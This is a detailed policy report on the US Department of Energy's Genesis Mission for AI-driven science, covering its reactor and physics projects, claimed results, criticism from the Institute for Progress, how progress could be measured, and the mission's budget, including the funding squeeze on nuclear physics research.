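A searchable collection of DOE's old nuclear data supports all four stages. For the last stage, Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus* page describes AI recommending actions under human oversight, while Argonne expects agents to manage routine tasks themselves and alert people when a decision is complex. That difference matters for safety and affects how many staff a plant would need.

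Idaho's main targets are to halve both the time needed to deploy a reactor and its operating costs. Argonne's more specific targets are to make design and licensing ten times faster and manufacturing three times faster, and to halve the operating staff. Even with those gains, deployment could be only twice as fast overall, because pouring concrete and testing components still take time. The regulator also decides how long its review takes, however quickly a company prepares its application.

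The team built a prototype with seed funding from ModCon and plans to put a production version on the Platform by March 2027. Companies have committed more than $200 million, of which over $30 million is cash for research at laboratories and universities. The rest includes software, computers, data and staff time.

Prometheus has a better plan for measuring progress than most other parts of the mission. The team says it will record how long a task takes before introducing AI, then publish that baseline and its test methods so that others can check any improvement. This should work well for tasks such as preparing a safety analysis. It will be much harder to show that Prometheus halved the time needed to build a reactor, because the award lasts three years and a reactor usually takes longer.

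### A physics project and weapons work

One of the October awards went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for lattice quantum chromodynamics, a way to calculate how quarks form particles such as protons. Physicists represent space and time as a grid, generate many possible states of the quark and gluon fields on it, and average the results. Finer grids give more accurate results, but generating enough independent states on them takes an enormous amount of computing.

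A trained model can propose samples faster, and the program then accepts or rejects each one using a rule that keeps the average correct. A poor model therefore wastes computing time but does not bias the answer. The Department of Energy has not said whether MIT will use this technique, but it is one of the safest ways to use AI in physics.

Weapons work is harder to check. Under one of the July challenges, NNSA and the Defense Department will connect AI agents to established simulation programs to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapon components, including large metal castings and forgings. A related challenge from February calls for a digital twin of the whole weapons complex, so that designers learn sooner whether a factory can make their designs. Engineers can test a casting, but without nuclear tests they cannot try out a complete weapon, so a mistake that an agent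 introduces into a simulation could be much harder to find.

### Results so far

Early in 2026 Gil told FedScoop, "We're going to show quite a lot of results this year." The table lists the main technical claims connected with the mission, including one that is so far only an announced target.

| Claim | Type | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus created the first digital twin of an operating reactor | Demonstration | Argonne's project page, without a date or paper |
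| AI controlled a simulated small reactor | Demonstration | Same page |
| AI-designed hardware is in an active test reactor | Demonstration | Same page, which does not identify the part |
| Engineering analysis takes hours where it used to take days | Faster computation | Same page, without the task or its accuracy |
| AI models run 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems | Faster computation | Gil's testimony to Congress in December 2025 |
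| The GridFM 2.0 project will simulate up to a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours | Faster computation | A target for a project that Brookhaven leads |

The hardware in the test reactor is the most tangible of these, because engineers had to make the part and judge it fit to install. It would be stronger evidence if the laboratories published how the part performed compared with a conventional one. The faster analysis could also be very useful, but only if its answers are as reliable as before.

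DOE does not appear to have credited the mission with a new scientific discovery, such as a material or a medical treatment. Its summary of the first year lists projects, company pledges and a supercomputer, which are resources for research rather than results. That is not surprising, since most teams had been selected less than five months earlier, but there is still very little evidence about whether the mission works.

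Much of the work also began before the mission. Gil described the speed-ups to Congress less than three weeks after Trump signed the order, so Genesis could hardly have produced them. Zhang found that some of the $320 million in awards came from competitions DOE opened in 2024. The reactor challenge builds on Idaho's work with digital twins, and the mission's plan to link supercomputers continues a DOE strategy from 2020, according to insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum ‘Genesis Mission’ Research Platform* (2025). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific discovery* traces the combination of AI, simulation and experiment to the laboratory's work on COVID-19 antibodies during the pandemic.

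The annual report to the president, due on 24 November 2026, should have given a fuller account. DOE released a public fact sheet that day but does not appear to have published the report or announced that Wright had delivered it. Wright may still have met the deadline, since the order allows the report to stay private.

### The Institute for Progress's criticism

IFP supports the mission and wants Congress to fund it, but shortly before the July awards it argued that DOE was trying to do too much by taking on 26 challenges while also building a platform. It recommended choosing a few goals with clear, measurable outcomes. For nuclear clean-up, for instance, DOE could state how much money it expects to save taxpayers.

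IFP also warned that the challenges and the Platform would compete for attention and money. A clean-up model mainly needs experts and data from Savannah River National Laboratory, plus time on a supercomputer, while a general platform needs common software and rules across all the laboratories. IFP wanted DOE to decide which to prioritize.

The budget supports IFP's concern. Dividing $293.76 million evenly among the 21 topics gives each about $14 million. By comparison, IFP notes that the Janelia Research Campus, a private biology institute with a budget of about $100 million a year, will focus entirely on using AI to understand the brain of one species of small fish.

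DOE does not appear to have answered IFP directly, and it lengthened the list later that July, but its public statements contain a partial answer. In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), Gil gave some firm targets, including by 2028 quantum computers that are not prone to errors, in the 2030s commercially viable fusion plants, and within a decade 100,000 trained scientists and engineers. An April fact sheet from the Department of Energy (2026) describes teams with shared governance and "a national milestone cadence". Gil seems to want the Platform to be useful to all of science. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he calls his vision an "Internet of Science".

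These targets are easier to check than most of the challenges, but meeting them would not show what Genesis contributed. Private companies were developing fusion plants and quantum computers long before the mission began and might succeed without it.

A better defence of the long list is that nobody knows in advance where AI will help most, and hundreds of small awards are a fairly cheap way to find out. That defence only works if DOE then drops the weak areas. IFP acknowledged that this would be politically difficult, because some laboratories would lose out and members of Congress might object. The next Phase II awards will be an early test of whether DOE is willing to do it.

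### How could anyone measure a doubling?

At the December 2025 hearing, Gil suggested judging the mission by its computing capacity, the size and quality of its datasets, how well its models solve problems, and whether scientists use them. All of these could double without any improvement in science. The White House has also described the aim as doubling the country's research output, which is different from raising productivity. If spending doubles along with output, productivity stays the same.

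Nor can DOE add up the speed-ups that individual teams report. If AI makes a step that takes a fraction *p* of a project's time *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes a simulation 1,000 times faster, the effect on the whole project depends on how much of the project's time the simulation used to take. A project that spent half its time on the simulation would go almost exactly twice as fast, while one that spent a tenth would go only about 11% faster. The rest of the time goes on things like building equipment, running experiments and checking results, which the faster simulation doesn't shorten.

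Papers or patents per dollar would be easy to count, but AI can raise the number of papers just by making them easier to write. Citations are a better sign of influence, though they take years to build up and citation rates vary by field. For individual tasks, the Prometheus method of recording a baseline first is probably the best available.

Researchers could use the competition to test the effect of the funding. DOE's reviewers turned down thousands of proposals, and some must have been nearly as good as the winners. Researchers could follow both groups for several years and compare their results, as economists have done with DOE's grants to small businesses. This would measure the combined effect of the money and the tools, because winners get both. To separate the two effects, DOE could give some rejected teams access to the Platform without a grant, preferably choosing them by lottery.

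## Where does the money come from, and does it displace other science?

Congress has given DOE only about $265 million specifically for the kind of AI research that Genesis does. Most of the rest of the money has come from existing research budgets. The $265 million was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law Trump signed in July 2025, four months before the Genesis order. The law provided $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for NNSA. This money probably makes up most of the roughly $300 million that UIDP counted as appropriated for Genesis.

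DOE's first two rounds of research funding were more than twice as large.

| Funding | Amount | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|
| First awards, December 2025 | $320 million | Partly the budget law, partly DOE's ordinary budgets |
| Grant competition, March 2026 | $293.76 million | DOE funds from fiscal 2026 and earlier years |

These sums overlap with the $265 million. For example, the $40 million for the American Science Cloud came from the budget law and is also part of the first awards. Even if DOE put the whole $150 million for civilian work into these two rounds, it would still need about $460 million from its other funds. In *DOE Office of Nuclear Physics Report*, a set of slides for nuclear physicists, Stephenson (2026) described the competition's money as "prior and current fiscal year funds". At the July summit, Gil also said the research awards would use over $250 million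 from DOE's budget, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

In March 2026, DOE announced another $320 million, separate from the first Genesis awards, for 217 university and industry projects across the physical sciences (Department of Energy, 2026). So DOE was still making ordinary grants while it set up Genesis.

But the overall budget was hardly growing. Congress gave the Office of Science $8.24 billion in fiscal 2025 and $8.25 billion in fiscal 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Those figures exclude the supplemental AI money in 2025 and some repurposed infrastructure funds in 2026. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding* explains that the infrastructure funds brought the 2026 total to $8.4 billion. With a flat budget, a new programme of this size leaves less money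 for others.

### The $5 billion in federal commitments

In July 2026 the White House announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to Genesis. Wilkinson reports that about 15 agencies are involved. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) mentions this sum together with the 278 research projects DOE had selected, but those projects account for only about 5% of it.

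No public breakdown of the full amount appears to exist. The table lists the parts that officials have described, assuming that DOE's awards count toward the total.

| Agency | Amount | Period | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE | Over $250 million | Fiscal 2026 and earlier funds | Research awards |
| Defense Department | Over $200 million | Fiscal 2026 | Planned commitment |
| Defense Department | Over $1.3 billion | A later year | Planned commitment |
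| National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and others | About $3.2 billion, by subtraction | Not stated | Not stated separately |

The Defense Department's share is therefore about 30% of the total, and most of it is for a later year. The White House said the whole sum covers "research awards, funding opportunities, specialized scientific datasets and research facilities", according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. Some of those datasets and facilities probably existed before Genesis.

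Very little of the $5 billion looks like new money. Kratsios told the House science committee that it would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and said at the same hearing that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Agencies can only commit money that Congress has already given them or that they hope to get. Congress had passed the 2026 budgets in January, before most agencies joined the mission, and still had not passed the 2027 ones. So the $5 billion is mostly existing or expected funding that agencies have decided to spend on AI for science. It may include projects they would have funded anyway, but nobody outside government can tell how many without a breakdown.

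The $2.5 billion that companies have pledged is separate.

### A new office with no budget

On 20 November 2025, four days before Trump signed the order, DOE announced an Office of AI and Quantum (AIQ) and an Office of Fusion. Adrian Cho reported in *Science* that scientists feared DOE would build them from pieces of the Office of Science, leaving it with whatever the White House cared about least. A former senior manager at the Office of Science thought the new offices might be "performative", but also believed the Office of Science was being pushed aside.

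Zhang (2026) reports in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that DOE hadn't announced any plans to move programmes into the new offices by April 2026. The heads of two Office of Science divisions, Hal Finkel and Bindu Nair, were leading key parts of Genesis. AIQ was meant to oversee the mission, but Congress had given it no money.

The White House tried to change that in its request for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, by asking for $1.2 billion for AIQ. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists the whole amount on one line, without dividing it by purpose. Most of the description concerns buying and operating supercomputers, including Lux, Equinox and Solstice, and improving the laboratories that house them. AIQ would also track the mission's performance and support work on quantum computers.

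In the same request, the White House proposed cutting the Office of Science by 13%, to $7.14 billion. The cuts vary a lot by field.

| Office of Science division | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and environmental research | $854 million | $396 million | −54% |
| Basic energy sciences | $2,528 million | $2,146 million | −15% |
| High energy (particle) physics | $1,235 million | $1,120 million | −9% |
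| Nuclear physics | $866 million | $791 million | −9% |
| Fusion | $806 million | $755 million | −6% |
| Advanced computing | $1,116 million | $1,104 million | −1% |

Environmental research would lose the most because the White House wanted to end most climate research, which it would have targeted even without Genesis. The fusion research budget would rise by 7%, but the White House wanted to cut the American contribution to ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, by more than half.

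Zhang explains that the $1.2 billion for AIQ would come from money Congress had set aside in the 2021 infrastructure law for hydrogen hubs, which are regional projects for producing and using hydrogen. It would not come from the proposed $1.1 billion cut, although the two amounts are close.

This also explains how the administration could present the request as an increase. All the offices under Gil would together receive $8.38 billion, $116 million more than in 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. But the hydrogen money can only be spent once, and the cuts would lower the base from which DOE plans later research budgets. The increase would also go largely to computers, while most of the losses would fall on research.

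### What Congress has done

In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that gave the Office of Science $8.525 billion. The committee's *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary* compares this with $8.4 billion for 2026, including the supplement, which makes the increase about 1%. The committee wanted more of this total to go to AI and Genesis but did not fund AIQ. It also asked DOE for more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs, AGU (2026) reports. That request was reasonable because $1.2 billion was on a single budget line.

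In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that also left out the $1.2 billion office. It recommended a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three existing DOE offices, according to Wilkinson. This is more than the whole March grant competition, so Genesis could still grow. But a ceiling limits what the offices may spend on the mission and does not by itself add to their budgets.

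No final bill appears to have passed by 5 December. A continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at the previous year's funding, expires at midnight on 11 December. These laws usually prevent agencies from starting new programmes, so AIQ can't expect its own budget until Congress passes a final bill. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and that he had "no bigger priority in my life than Congress".

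The Energy Sciences Coalition welcomed the continued investments in the House and Senate bills but was concerned about shortfalls in both, which it said only more resources could fix. The House bill would still provide much more money than the White House requested.

### Nuclear physics: a record budget and less research

The loudest complaints that Genesis takes money from other science have come from nuclear physics. DOE provides about 95% of US funding for the field, so a group that loses a DOE grant has few other funders to turn to.

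In March 2026, the leaders of the American Physical Society's Division of Nuclear Physics sent Congress a letter titled *Support for research in nuclear physics*. They thanked Congress for the largest nuclear physics budget ever, but warned that DOE had told researchers to expect cuts of a third to most research budgets. They expected over a third of university groups to lose their funding. They attributed the cuts to Congress telling DOE to give priority to operating its facilities and not providing a separate appropriation for Genesis.

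More specific figures spread through *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI* (Almeida, 2026), a blog post by a company that sells grant-writing software. Almeida wrote that research grants had fallen by 18% to about $196 million, that Genesis would take another 10% from each Office of Science programme, and that nothing would be left to renew the third of grants that were expiring. Almeida gave no source for these figures.

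DOE's own figures show a smaller fall. The table groups the budget lines in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

| Nuclear physics | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $239.6 million | $209.9 million | −12% | $147.8 million |
| Running facilities | $467.9 million | $481.4 million | +3% | $443.6 million |
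| Construction and equipment | $118.1 million | $174.9 million | +48% | $200.0 million |
| Total | $825.6 million | $866.1 million | +5% | $791.4 million |

The 18% probably comes from an earlier version of the 2026 budget. In March, Rameika and Mantica (2026), in *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP) 101*, put research at 23% of the total, or roughly $199 million, 17% less than in 2025. Stephenson's June slides listed it at 24%, and the amount matches the $209.9 million in the table. DOE may have moved a little money back to research between March and June, or counted some items differently.

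The total rose by about $41 million, but the research line fell by $30 million because funding rose by $14 million for running facilities and by $57 million for construction and equipment. Most of the extra construction money went to the Electron-Ion Collider, a machine at Brookhaven for studying the inside of protons. Nuclear physicists had themselves made it their top priority for a new facility.

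Any money for Genesis comes out of the $209.9 million that is left. DOE's tables don't list it separately, so they can't be used to check the 10% figure. It is also unclear what the 10% refers to. A tenth of the research money would be $21 million, leaving other nuclear research 21% below its 2025 level. A tenth of the whole nuclear physics budget would be $87 million, leaving that research almost 50% below its 2025 level. The one-third cut in the physicists' letter is between the two.

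Even a moderate cut can be very hard on groups whose grants are ending. If all research money went to three-year grants, a third of it would come up for renewal each year. If DOE funded the other grants as promised, the whole cut would have to come from that third. A 12% cut would then remove about 36% of the money for renewals, and a one-third cut would remove all of it. This is a simplification, since much of the money goes to national laboratories, but it shows how the one-third cut in the letter could result in no renewals, as Almeida claims. DOE does not appear to have published how many groups it turned down.

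The 2027 request would cut research by another 30%, to $147.8 million, while giving the collider $45 million more. The House committee would raise the total to $871 million, but Stephenson says research would still lose about $10 million because the collider would get the same $45 million increase. Nuclear physicists would therefore face a funding problem even without Genesis.

### The merger with particle physics

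On 18 March 2026 DOE told scientists that it was merging its nuclear physics and high energy physics offices. The two fields' budget requests had been separate since the late 1970s (McKenzie, 2026, *DOE Reorganizes Office of Science*). By May, Regina Rameika, the head of high energy physics, was in charge of both (Rameika, 2026, *High Energy and Nuclear Physics [HENP]*).

Cho's *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* (2026) reports that all the physicists interviewed expected their funding to be squeezed to help pay for Genesis. Nuclear physicists were more worried than particle physicists because their programme is smaller. DOE said it merged the two programmes because of "synergy" between the fields. Young-Kee Kim, a particle physicist at the University of Chicago, said DOE had lost so many staff that it had to consolidate.

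Kim's explanation is plausible, since DOE also combined 11 of the Office of Science's operations offices into five. The merger does not move any research money, and the 2027 request still lists the two fields separately, but the merger could make it easier to shift money between them later.

### Gil's denial and how far the charge holds

In November 2026 Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, in an interview with Zhang.

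Gil has a good case against the strongest version of the charge. DOE's 2026 total for nuclear physics is exactly what Congress enacted, so there is no sign that DOE took money out of the field's budget. The drop in the research line has another explanation, and the White House wanted to pay for AIQ with hydrogen funding, not research grants.

DOE paid for the March competition from existing funds. Without a separate appropriation, any money the Office of Science spends on Genesis projects is unavailable for ordinary grants, so a weaker version of the charge is harder to deny. DOE could show how large the effect is by publishing how much each programme contributed.

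However, some of the money returns to the same fields. The competition included topics in particle and nuclear physics, and MIT won one of the larger awards for its quark calculations. The 2025 budget law also supported research in high energy physics, according to Rameika's slides. But a nine-month Phase I award is a poor substitute for a three-year grant, because a doctoral student usually needs support for much longer.

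### Is the shift worth making?

Gil's argument for spending on AI is that AI and quantum computers are the new scientific instruments of our time. In an interview, *Darío Gil* (Nuwer, 2026), he compared them to the telescope and the microscope and said they would help scientists understand very complex systems. If he's right, a few percent of the research budget is money well spent on AI, just as building a telescope can be a better use of money than hiring more astronomers.

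Nuclear physics offers some support for this. DOE says its experiments have produced datasets that took decades to analyse. At the CEBAF accelerator in Virginia, researchers have used AI models to predict faults before they affect the beam, which could give every experiment there more useful time. Such gains help many research groups at once, while an ordinary grant usually helps one.

Kratsios told the House science committee that there had been a "real decline" in grants that aim for groundbreaking or unusual ideas. If so, cutting ordinary grants would lose less than it seems to. But he did not show that the groups losing money were the less original ones, and cutting whichever grants happen to expire is a bad way to identify those groups.

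The best argument against the shift is that AI depends on the research it might displace. Scientists have to design the experiments, run the detectors and judge whether a model's answer makes sense. The division's leaders wrote that they were excited about AI and wanted DOE's facilities to run, "but they cannot run without us". Almeida adds that a model trained on old measurements will eventually need new ones. A research group that closes is also hard to rebuild, because its students and staff leave for other work.

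The strength of this objection depends on the amounts. Moving a few percent of the budget into AI is a reasonable bet, even if many of the projects fail. But the 2027 request would make much larger changes, cutting nuclear physics research to 38% below its 2025 level and spending $1.2 billion mainly on computers. A coalition statement published by the Association of American Universities (AAU) estimates that the proposed research cuts would leave DOE with more than 5,000 fewer researchers within a year, which would mean fewer scientists to use the new computers.

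### Cuts at other agencies

The White House also proposed cutting NSF by 54%, NASA's science programmes by 47% and the National Institutes of Health by 10%, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). NSF and NASA are both meant to contribute to Genesis.

The proposed cuts are too large for Genesis to be their main reason. NSF's budget is about $9 billion, so the cut would save nearly $5 billion in one year from that agency alone. Federal commitments to Genesis total about the same amount, and some of them cover more than one year. The administration had also tried to cut science agencies deeply before Genesis existed.

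NSF has moved money toward technology, much as DOE is accused of doing. In June 2026 the head of a unit in its mathematics and physical sciences directorate told staff that their budget for the year had fallen by 30%, from about $260 million. *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, in the newsletter higheredscience, connects the cut to a new technology initiative. That initiative has no clear link to Genesis, so the cut isn't evidence that Genesis took the money. But the cut will make it harder for a physicist who loses a DOE grant to get one from NSF instead.
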